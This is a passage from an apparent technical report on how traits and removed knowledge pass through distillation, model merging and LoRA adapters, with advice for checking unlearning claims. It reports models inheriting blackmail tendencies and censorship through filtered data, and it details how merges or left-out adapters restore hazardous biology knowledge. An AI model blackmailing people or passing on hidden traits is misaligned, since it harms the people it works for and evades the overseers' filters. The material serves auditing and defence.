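Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a case like this with small image networks in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. They trained each network on both digits and clothing, then taught a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A student that started from the unaltered network was trained only on the teacher's outputs for digits. With convolutional networks, which are built to recognise local patterns, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. With a simpler, very narrow network, the student confused the two at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider versions passed on less. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: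 the guarantee applies only if the network uses overlapping features to process the teacher's training example and the student's training input.

In a language model, unlike in the two-weight example, the same weights serve many subjects, so the pull from cooking text could restore some knowledge of the virus. A good unlearning method limits this pull. RMU and gradient difference both try to leave the model's behaviour on the retain set unchanged. If they succeed, M0 and M1 give nearly the same outputs on ordinary text, so JΔ is close to zero there and training on M0's outputs would change M1 little. This suggests that the risk is greatest where unlearning visibly damaged M1's general abilities, which is also where a developer is most likely to want to use M0 to repair them.

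Harmless fine-tuning alone can revive removed knowledge, so even a clear rise in M1's hazard scores after training on M0's ordinary text would not prove that M0 supplied the knowledge. To find out, the developer would need to compare M1 with a second copy trained on text that a teacher without the knowledge generated from the same prompts.

### When the effect appears

Researchers disagree about how the signal gets from the data into a language model. Their explanations lead to different predictions about which training runs are at risk.

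Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace the signal to a small share of the tokens. Teachers with different favourite animals mostly write the same numbers, but they would choose differently at about 5–18% of positions. Schrodi and colleagues call the tokens at these positions divergence tokens. Training only on divergence tokens still transferred the preference, while training only on the other tokens transferred little or nothing. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from two different models with the same preference mostly suppressed the effect. On this account, a dataset from one teacher with uniform prompts is riskier than a varied one. Gisler and colleagues' result is compatible with this because their paraphrases were the teacher's own answers, whereas Schrodi and colleagues reworded the prompts given to the teacher.

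*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect in terms of the model's internal signals. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to those signals to push a model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that the system prompt about the animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher wrote. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect.

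This explanation predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested on one Qwen model, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred to a student. The explanation also accounts for why traits fail to transfer between different base models, which represent the same idea with different vectors. If it is right, the traits most likely to transfer are those that adding a single vector can produce, which would exclude a list of addresses.

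In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common way of training an adapter. The adapter's capacity depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers such as Adam that scale each weight's updates separately.

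Treating full fine-tuning as a safeguard on this basis would be unwise, because the digit classifier has no adapter and still shows the effect strongly. Cloud and colleagues also obtained many of their results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt used in testing. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. With no system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, against 8.9% before training. A checker who tests a release with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

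Another experiment suggests that the fragility comes from the student's training and that the data still contains the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt under which a model best predicts a dataset. SALVE recovered the teacher's trait from some datasets that had no effect on students. Two small changes to the training then made such students pick up the trait: adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt, and training only the part of the model that converts tokens into internal signals. A dataset that had no effect on one student may therefore still affect another.

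### Traits that pass between model families

Cloud told VentureBeat that developers could reduce the risk by using teachers from a different model family or with a different base model. That should weaken transfer that depends on similar weights, but other traits have passed between families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under certain conditions, normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism and Stalin.

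In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a study of this problem in Gemini 3 Flash, a production model. After fine-tuning, the model had three unwanted traits. It expressed distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. To find the source, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model supplied the answers. The fine-tuned model still doubted the date and blackmailed when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they were the ones Olmo 3 had trained on. Its distress depended much less on which model supplied the answers.

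The researchers then tried filtering out the prompts where an answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000) or involved role-play (540). Deleting the date prompts had almost no effect on the date confusion, and deleting the role-play prompts had almost no effect on the blackmail. Each trait disappeared when the researchers kept the prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's.

Replacing an answer gives the student an example of what to do in that situation, which deleting it does not. Without that example, the student may generalise from milder examples elsewhere in the data or adopt the character that the remaining answers suggest. Google DeepMind could not tell which had happened, but considered subliminal learning an unlikely cause because Gemini 3 Flash and the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not start from the same weights. The students also doubted the date less often than the teacher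 and blackmailed more often, so they did not simply copy its rates.

A replication with open models tested whether the result depended on Gemini. It used 20,000 general prompts and mostly paired teachers and students from different families. One teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects censored in China. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples built from its answers as related to China. After training on the rest, a student based on Llama-3.2-3B denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1%. Adding 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model lowered the rate to about 5%, whereas adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

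The filter probably removed almost everything about China, but the model still picked up the habit. Text on other subjects, perhaps politics in general, must have carried it. A more thorough search for text about China would not have prevented this.

Blackmail was less predictable. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. After training on Gemma's answers, a student based on Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, while the rate for one based on Nemotron 3 Super rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play examples left the Nemotron student at 26%, and replacing their answers with a better-behaved model's lowered its rate to 8.7%. Both students had the same teacher and prompts, so knowing the teacher's faults is not enough to predict what a student will inherit.

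### A student that did not inherit censorship

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports no such effect from a censored teacher. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested it for political censorship. All three work at CTGT, a company that offers AI to financial firms, and they were studying the company's own models.

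Each sensitive question had a matching one about another country. For example, they asked what had caused the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and also asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtracted the score for the matching question. This separates avoidance of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. On 76 pairs of political questions, the average gaps were:

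| Model | Censorship gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training on the teacher's answers | −1.39 |

CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that models trained this way are safe to use. It also published the questions, evaluation code and models, so others can check the scores.

CTGT's study and the open replication differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. CTGT's training data was about finance, while the replication used general prompts that probably included some politics. CTGT's student, GPT-OSS-120B, is a large model that had already been trained to behave as an assistant. The replication's student, Llama-3.2-3B, is a small pretrained model that had to learn this from the teacher's answers. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. CTGT's result is good evidence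 that a student does not always inherit its teacher's habits, but a developer with different data or a different student can't assume the same result.

### Whether these channels carry knowledge

The experiments above show distress, blackmail and censorship passing through filtered data. These are dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way, rather than knowledge. A model that denies a massacre, for example, may still have the facts about it. Restoring removed knowledge would require the student to produce correct information that it could not produce before.

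Experiments on favourite animals cannot settle this, because the student already had the concept of an owl. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such tests do not show whether the student acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept the teacher favoured. The transfer is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how training on their outputs changed the probability of all 30 answers. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of green more than that of emerald. A preference can survive this imprecision, but a fact such as an address has to transfer exactly to be useful.

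*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of new knowledge. The researchers created a small, randomly weighted neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Its behaviour is arbitrary, so no language model could have learned it from existing text. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model on 50,000 examples until its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. This teacher then extended lists of words and answered general instructions. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from both the text and the teacher's probabilities, then trained a copy of the original model on what was left.

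When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, it explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula, so it had acquired some of the more complex pattern. When it learned only from the teacher's text, it explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results. New information can therefore pass through unrelated data, but in this test it did so only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

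Dubiński and colleagues also tested an ability that the student already had weakly. The original model counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time. The researchers trained a teacher to do it well, then trained a student on the teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. Training both teacher and student only through adapters on the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. A student from another model family did not improve. Text alone was enough here, probably because training only had to strengthen an existing ability.

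An unlearned model such as M1 may still have the knowledge in a dormant form, and so resembles the student that could already count letters a little, while a model that never had the knowledge resembles the student facing the random network. M0's text on unrelated subjects is therefore more likely to restore suppressed knowledge than to supply missing knowledge. This is an inference, since neither student had been through unlearning.

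Unlike skills, facts can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied pure memorisation by training a teacher on random points with random labels. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%. With three possible labels, the student labelled about half of the unseen points correctly, compared with about 30% for a student trained on the labels alone. In some other settings, the student recovered every unseen label. A teacher based on GPT-2 also passed on some of its random associations between token sequences and labels.

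The teacher's probabilities for some memorised items revealed others of the same kind that the student had not seen. Passing on a teacher's probabilities for part of a forget set may therefore expose the rest. The result does not show that probabilities on unrelated data, such as cooking recipes, would reveal a memorised address. The leak was strong only at a high temperature, and in the experiments with a small transformer it vanished at a very low one.

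No published experiment appears to show unrelated data carrying an unlearned fact, or a newly taught fact about the world, into a language model. The evidence so far supports assuming that a teacher's text can pass on dispositions and may reactivate dormant knowledge. A teacher's output probabilities call for more caution, particularly when teacher and student have nearly the same weights. These probabilities have transmitted part of a new skill, so it would be hard to justify claiming that they cannot transmit facts.

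### Checks beyond searching the text

Filtering the generated data for biology helps against text that openly teaches the subject, but a record of that filtering gives no assurance about signals the filter cannot detect. The simplest additional precaution is to change the teacher. In the example, the developer could keep the prompts, discard M0's answers and have another model write new ones. M1 itself could do this if its answers are good enough, since its outputs should not pull the student towards M0. A model from another family would also avoid the pull between similar weights, but the developer would then need to check that model's own knowledge and habits.

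If the developer wants to keep M0's data, SALVE is one way to examine it. In tests with four animals, 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the teacher's favourite. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the student's weights instead. The method is to train on several different datasets from the same teacher and look for the change shared by all the resulting updates. This can reveal an inherited trait even if nobody knows in advance what it is. Subtracting the shared change suppresses the trait with little effect on other performance.

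The published tests of both methods cover preferences and similar traits. A protein sequence removed from a model might not correspond to any short prompt or to a single direction in the weights, so a clean result from either method should not count as evidence that such knowledge is absent.

Changing how the student trains is less dependable. Liminal training penalises the student for departing from its original outputs, heavily at first and then gradually less. It had worked on small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora applied it to the digit classifier, the student still recognised 49% of the digits, compared with 55% without the penalty. The penalty slowed the transfer early in training, but the student caught up as the penalty faded.

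## Checking merges with earlier checkpoints and other models

In the second step of the invented pipeline, the developer averages the fine-tuned model with a checkpoint saved before the unlearning. A merge like this takes minutes and uses no training data, so the checker has no text to search for the removed subject. If the record names the models and their proportions, the checker can instead work out how much of the removal survives.

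### Why developers merge

Merging can combine the strengths of several models, such as a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, with little computation. It can also restore skills that a model lost during fine-tuning. *Model Merging* describes two language models, one fine-tuned for animal sounds and the other for robotics, that had become worse at following instructions. Merging each with its base model restored this skill.

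Developers also average checkpoints from a single training run. Some do this during pretraining, in place of the usual gradual reduction in step size. A common variant is a running average, which the training software updates after every step:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current weights

A running average of the weights kept during unlearning is a merge with earlier checkpoints, though the developer may not think of it as one. If the average starts at the original model, M0, then M0's weights still have a share of α^k after k steps, where α is the decay rate of the average. With α = 0.999 and 200 steps of unlearning, that share is 82%, so if the developer released the averaged copy, it would be close to the original model.

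### How each method treats the removal

Let d be the removal update to the weights, so that M1 = M0 + d. Let S be a specialist that the developer fine-tuned from M0, and let s be the fine-tuning update, so that S = M0 + s.

Plain averaging takes the mean of each pair of corresponding weights. It halves d whether the other model is M0 or the specialist:

(M1 + M0) / 2 = M0 + d/2

(M1 + S) / 2 = M0 + d/2 + s/2

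A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from. The specialist's task vector is S − M0, which equals s. Adding it to M1 keeps the whole removal:

M1 + (S − M0) = M0 + d + s

The result is very different if the developer measures the specialist's difference from M1:

M1 + (S − M1) = S = M0 + s

The removal has cancelled out, and the "merged" model is the specialist. This mistake is easy to make if M1 is the developer's current model and a script treats it as the base. Developers often multiply the difference by a strength λ before adding it, which here gives M0 + (1 − λ)d + λs. When λ = 0.5, this is the average of M1 and the specialist.

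TIES merging is designed to reduce conflicts between task vectors. It first sets all but the largest entries in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative entries separately and chooses the sign whose total has the larger magnitude. Finally, it averages the entries with that sign and adds the result to the base model. Since d is also a difference from M0, TIES can keep some of its entries and discard others.

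Suppose a model has two weights, both 1.0 in M0. Unlearning changes them by −0.6 and −0.1, and the specialist's training changes them by +0.2 and +0.5. These numbers are invented, and the TIES row leaves out the method's first step.

| Model | First weight | Second weight | What remains of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | all |
| Average of M1 and M0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | half |
| Average of M1 and S | 0.80 | 1.20 | half |
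| M1 + (S − M0) | 0.60 | 1.40 | all |
| M1 + (S − M1) | 1.20 | 1.50 | none |
| TIES merge of d and s, added to M0 | 0.40 | 1.50 | all at the first weight, none at the second |

Less of the removal is left as the developer averages in more models that didn't go through it. If only one of five models did, the average keeps a fifth of d. A specialist fine-tuned from M1 is safer to merge, because averaging it with M1 gives M0 + d + s/2, which keeps all of d. But the specialist's training may have revived dormant knowledge, and s would include that change.

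Developers can also use task vectors to remove knowledge. They fine-tune a copy of a model on the forget set, measure how its weights changed and subtract some or all of that change from the model they want to clean. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) measure the change from the pretrained model, and they note that earlier work measured it from the model being cleaned. Two developers who both report subtracting "the forget-set task vector" could therefore have subtracted different changes.

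### How much knowledge returns

Losing half of d can restore more or less than half of the knowledge, because a model's answer to a multiple-choice question changes only when one option overtakes another. Suppose M0 scores the right answer 4 points above its nearest rival, and unlearning reduces that lead by 5 points. In M1, the right answer is then 1 point behind, so the model gets the question wrong. With half the removal, the right answer leads by 1.5 points, and the model gets the question right again. If M0's lead had been only 2 points, half the removal would leave the right answer 0.5 points behind. Real networks are less regular than this example because their scores do not change in proportion to their weights.

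The most useful figures for language models come from *FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study with another purpose. It considers organisations that each hold part of a forget set and cannot share it. Each organisation trains an adapter to suppress its part, and another organisation trains an adapter to preserve general knowledge. A central server merges the adapters into a single update, multiplies it by a scale factor γ and adds it to the original model. The model at γ = 0.5 is therefore the plain average of the original model and the model at γ = 1, apart from rounding.

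On Zephyr-7B, the biology hazard score changed as follows:

| γ | Biology hazard score | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 63.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| 0.7 | 54.1% | 53.1% |
| 0.9 | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 42.4% | 48.3% |
| 1.2 | 32.6% | 40.4% |

Halving the update from γ = 1 restored 86% of the lost hazard score. It also repaired nearly all the damage to general knowledge, so a developer who averaged the models to repair that damage would have considered the merge a success.

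The other experiments in *FIRM* show that the 86% figure does not hold in general. The next table compares a full update with a half-sized update in four more settings. The Harry Potter and fictional-author scores measure how closely the model's answers match the wording of reference answers.

| Model and removed subject | Original | Full update | Half update | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
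| Llama-3-8B, hazardous biology | 70.9 | 46.4 | 70.0 | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B, Harry Potter | 50.6 | 4.6 | 28.4 | 52% |
| Zephyr-7B, Harry Potter | 44.1 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 28% |
| Zephyr-7B, fictional authors | 96.7 | 70.0 | 73.9 | 14% |

For biology, the score barely changed until the update passed a certain size and then fell steeply, so halving the full update undid most of the removal. For Harry Potter on Zephyr-7B, the score was already almost zero at three-quarters of the full update shown here, so the removal could withstand some dilution. For the fictional authors, small updates caused most of the drop and larger ones added little. Shah and colleagues used an RMU-style method on three layers for biology. For the other two subjects, they updated the whole network with gradient ascent, which raises the prediction error on the forget set. The differences may come from the method as much as from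 the subject.

### Direct tests of merging with the original

In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed an unlearned model with its original as the last stage of a removal method. They made CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, forget the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then mixed in the original weights to repair CLIP's other abilities.

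| Original model's share | Removed aeroplanes recognised | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet, a broader image test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
| 65% | 8.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| 70% | 12.8% | 66.7% | 43.5% |
| 90% | 68.8% | 78.7% | 60.5% |

The original model recognised 69.2% of the aeroplanes. Here the removal held easily in an equal average with the original, but failed when the original's share reached somewhere between 70% and 90%. The removal had also nearly destroyed the model's general abilities, so it was much stronger than one a developer would want to release without repair.

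General accuracy kept rising as the original model's share of the merge increased. A developer who chose the proportions by general accuracy alone would therefore tend to choose a mix that restores the removed knowledge of aeroplanes.

The coefficient in the same experiment is easy to misread. The paper's formula gives α as the share of the unlearned model, but its results make sense only if α is the share of the original, as in the table above. A merge with a 0.9 share of the unlearned model recognises none of the removed aeroplanes, whereas one with a 0.9 share of the original recognises nearly all that the original did.

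In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2025) removed a random tenth of the training images from a smaller image classifier with three different methods. They then tested mixtures of the original and unlearned weights, and none removed the images as effectively as the fully unlearned model. They did find better models by training a third set of weights, using a loss that rewarded forgetting, and mixing all three sets. Mixing in the original weights can therefore be part of a good removal, but in this experiment this required further training against the forget set.

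Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, made similar mixtures of language models that had unlearned news articles or books. As the mixture shifted from the original weights towards the unlearned ones, the model lost its memory of the exact text before deeper forgetting occurred. A model halfway between the two may therefore be unable to quote an article but still able to answer questions about it. A checker who tested only for copied passages could miss that remaining knowledge.

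A merge with an older model can also fail to restore anything. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes mixing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, with its base model to recover what it had forgotten. Even a small share of the base made performance worse, and the damage was severe for another model, OpenThinker3-7B. The researchers suspected that the weights had moved too far apart for a straight mixture to work. If an unlearned model's hazard score stays low after a merge, the checker should also test its general abilities, because the merge may have damaged the model.

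Even if the merged model scores low, the removed knowledge may have become easier to restore. Averaging M1 with M0 halves the distance to the original, which probably makes relearning easier, judging by Siddiqui and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. No study appears to have compared relearning speed before and after such a merge in a language model, so the developer should run a relearning test on the merged model.

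### Merging several models with different histories

When the parents are specialists, the number that have the removed knowledge also matters. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), a study of image models, found that merging preserves knowledge the parents share but can interfere with knowledge they don't. This suggests that a merge with several specialists made from M0 would be riskier than a merge with one, because they all have the removed knowledge. A merged model can also expose private training data from any one of its parents.

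Merging only models that have gone through the removal reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Cheng and Amiri looked for paths between pairs of unlearned models and measured how well the models along each path had forgotten. When the pair differed only in random seed, the worst model on the path scored up to 3.0 points worse on forgetting than the worse of the pair. When the pair used different kinds of optimiser, the gap reached 8.1 points. With RMU on news articles, the forgetting scores hardly changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100, where zero is ideal. Cheng and Amiri also found that combining models from such a path could make the removal more resistant to relearning.

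Removal updates can also overlap, which makes it hard to tell from test scores whether a particular one is present. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on invented medical reports and employment contracts. They then trained 20 separate adapters, each of which made this same model forget a different group of seven people.

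To see what each adapter contributed, the researchers merged the other 19 and tested the model on the group that the omitted adapter targeted. On average, the model's accuracy was only 5.64 percentage points higher than that of a model using the omitted adapter alone, and for one group it was no higher. If the adapters had worked independently, the model should have largely regained its knowledge of the omitted adapter's group.

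The adapters had similar material to remove, so they probably changed many of the same weights in similar ways. General damage to the model's ability to read such documents may also explain part of the effect. Either way, a model can do badly on a subject even when the update meant to remove it is missing, so a low score does not prove that the developer included every removal.

The merging method changed the outcome even when the adapters stayed the same. The original model answered 89.0% of the image questions about the latest targets correctly. After 50 removals, accuracy was 42.8% when the adapters were merged by adding task vectors, 39.5% with TIES, and 31.4% with a method that Wang and colleagues designed to reduce conflicts between removal updates. Leaving out an adapter also had a clearer effect with this last method, raising accuracy on its target by an average of 12.57 points.

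### Removing a parent exactly

A developer can also design a merge so that later removals are exact. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained model on each person's or organisation's data. They then add the resulting task vectors to the pretrained model. With three data sources, the merged model is

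M0 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃

If the third source asks for deletion, the developer subtracts t₃. This leaves M0 + t₁ + t₂, exactly the model the developer would have built without the third source.

Storing every task vector would take a lot of space, so Kuo and colleagues keep only the merged model and recreate t₃ when they need it. To do this, the developer must fine-tune on the third source's data again and get exactly the same weights. The developer must still have that data, the original random seed, and an identical software and hardware environment. If the repeated training differed even slightly, removal would leave part of t₃ in the model.

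The merging method saves a lot of retraining if deletions are common. Kuo and colleagues estimate that, when 500 data sources are deleted one at a time, retraining a single model on all the remaining data after each deletion would take 250 times as much training as the merging method. On average, about 250 sources would remain after each deletion, whereas the merging method retrains on only one.

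Simple merging loses accuracy as the number of sources grows, and more complex methods can make exact deletion impractical. TIES, for example, uses every task vector to decide which sign to keep at each weight. Removing one source can change those decisions, so the developer cannot simply subtract its task vector and must repeat the merge using all the others. Kuo and colleagues avoid this by choosing the signs at random before training and letting each copy change a weight only in the chosen direction. They also store a small mask for each source marking the weights its training changed, which recovers much of the lost accuracy. They tested this on up to 2,500 merged models, each with 700 million to 1.5 billion weights.

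Exact deletion requires a complete list of parents and their coefficients. If the developer averaged the three task vectors instead of adding them, they would have to subtract t₃/3 and then multiply the remaining update by 3/2 to get the average of the other two. If another parent was also trained on the deleted data, subtracting t₃ would not remove what that parent learned from it. The method also works only for data added in fine-tuning, so it could not remove hazardous biology that M0 learned in pretraining.

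### Checking a merge recipe

For the invented pipeline, the recipe fits on one line. If f is the change that instruction tuning made to M1, the second step produces

(M1 + f)/2 + M0/2 = M0 + d/2 + f/2

This line shows that the merge discarded half the removal along with half the instruction tuning. To write it, the developer has to identify the exact checkpoints and say whether each had been through the removal. Running averages also count as parents. If a parent was itself a merge, the developer should list its parents too. When that information is missing, the checker may have to search the weights for signs of an undeclared merge.

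The developer should name the model that each coefficient applies to, because "a 0.9 merge" could mean 90% of either parent. For task vectors, the developer should state the strength and name the model that each difference was measured from. For TIES, the developer should also state the share of entries kept and the factor applied to the final update. A checker can then repeat the merge and compare the resulting weights with the release.

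The order of the merge and the removal matters as much as the merge formula. In the pipeline, the developer merged the models after the removal, so the removal did not act on the merged model and the test results do not apply to it. They would apply if the developer had averaged the models first, then unlearned and tested the result.

A developer who saved d could try adding back the half lost in the merge, much as McKinney and colleagues suggest doing after further training. After a merge with a specialist, this gives M0 + d + s/2, which keeps the specialist's contribution. But after a plain average of M1 and M0, it gives M1 again, with whatever damage the developer was trying to repair. The developer then has to repair M1 another way, such as by fine-tuning on clean data, and test again for the removed knowledge.

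## Checking adapters made before the removal

In the last step of the invented pipeline, the developer attaches a mathematics adapter trained on M0. The merge in the previous step left M0 + d/2 + f/2, where d is the removal update and f is the instruction tuning. If a is the change that the adapter makes to the weights, the release is

M0 + d/2 + f/2 + a

This step keeps the surviving half of d, so it is less drastic than the merge. Other uses of adapters can undo the whole removal. This happens most simply when a developer stores the removal as an adapter and then leaves that file out of the release.

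### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

A language model does most of its work by multiplying its internal signals by large tables of weights, called matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + BAx

If W is an n × n matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. Every row of BA is a weighted sum of the r rows of A, so a low rank limits how the adapter can change W.

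A low rank also makes the adapter small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, reports that a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes.

After training, the developer can keep the adapter in its own file and attach it when the model runs, or fold it into the model by computing W' = W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary matrix. Folding avoids any extra delay when the model runs, as Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*.

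Many implementations also multiply BA by a scale factor. If the adapter contains the removal, loading it at half the intended scale gives the same weights as averaging the cleaned model with M0. In tests by Shah and colleagues, halving a removal update restored most of the lost hazard score.

### When the removal is stored as an adapter

A developer may choose to unlearn with an adapter because it takes little compute and is easy to reverse. *BLADE* (2026) presents one such method and says that disabling the adapters leaves the original model intact, which simplifies rollback, debugging and later removal requests. A release without the adapter is therefore M0.

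*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes UUE, a method from November 2026 in which the removal depends on one small file. UUE inserts an extra matrix U into some of the model's middle layers, where it turns a signal h into Uh. U leaves every signal unchanged at first, and the method then calculates a U that disrupts the signals for forget-set text and barely alters those for retain-set text. The model's own weights stay frozen.

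On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered the biology hazard score from 64.5% to 37.0% and the general knowledge score from 60.8% to 48.7%. Wang and colleagues state that "removing the adapter restores the original block computation". A copy released without the U matrices would therefore have a biology hazard score of 64.5% again, even if the removal record correctly gave 37.0% for the model the developer tested. The copy would also regain the lost general knowledge, so it would look better than expected in a quick quality check.

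This could happen if a developer uploads only the main weights, or if someone else converts those weights to another format without knowing the adapter exists. Folding the adapter into the main weights before release prevents both mistakes. A developer could also fold in UUE's matrix, which is not a LoRA product, by multiplying it with the matrix applied directly before it and saving the result. Folding does not make the removal deeper, because anyone who obtains a separate LoRA adapter file can subtract BA from the folded weights and recover M0, apart from rounding.

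Some systems deliberately keep the original model in use. *MLUBench* (2026), a test of repeated unlearning in models that read images and text, describes a system with two copies of the model LLaVA. When a prompt calls for a particular unlearning adapter, the system merges that adapter into one copy and uses that copy to answer. All other prompts go to the unchanged copy. The removal therefore also depends on the system sorting prompts correctly, and anyone who receives the files receives the original model.

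In the method that Cha and colleagues propose, LoKU, detaching the adapter does not restore the original, because the base weights change too:

1. The developer estimates which weights matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.
2. The developer builds an adapter whose product, B\*A\*, approximates those weights.
3. The developer subtracts that product from the base, giving W\* = W − B\*A\*. Base and adapter together still equal W, so the model's behaviour has not changed yet.
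4. The developer trains the adapter to unlearn the forget set and leaves W\* frozen.

In an invented example, a single weight is originally 1.0 and the adapter starts at 0.3, so the base becomes 0.7. Unlearning then moves the adapter to −0.1, which gives the tested model a weight of 0.6. If the model were released without its adapter, the weight would be 0.7, which is neither the original nor the tested value. If someone attached the trained adapter to the original base by mistake, the weight would be 0.9.

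LoKU worked well when the altered base and the trained adapter were used together. On a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights, a measure of how much of the targeted text the model reproduced fell from 67.6% to 0.5%. These figures apply to the combination, so the record should identify both files.

### Attaching an old adapter to a cleaned model

Developers have a strong reason to reuse old adapters after a removal. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if retraining each adapter for a new base model takes four GPU-hours, a provider with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them all.

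Attaching an adapter trained on M0 to M1 keeps all of d, just as adding a specialist's task vector measured from M0 does. But the adapter can bring back the removed knowledge if its training data included that knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) tested adapters by training them on facts that the base model did not know. The adapters learned almost all of these facts, except when 3,000 new facts were mixed with well-known ones and ten passes through the data were not enough.

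In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) put facts into an adapter on a frozen base model, then tried to unlearn some of them by changing only the adapter. On a Llama model with three billion weights, the targeted fact was absent from 77.4% of the answers afterwards, while 71.6% of answers about facts meant to stay were still correct. A developer could try to clean a contaminated adapter this way, but discarding it is safer, because these results suggest that much of the unwanted material would remain.

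An adapter trained on M0 may hold less of the removed material than its training data suggests. Training changes weights most on text the model predicts badly, and M0 already predicted much of this material well. An adapter trained on M1 with the same data would probably hold more of the material. No study appears to have compared the two adapters.

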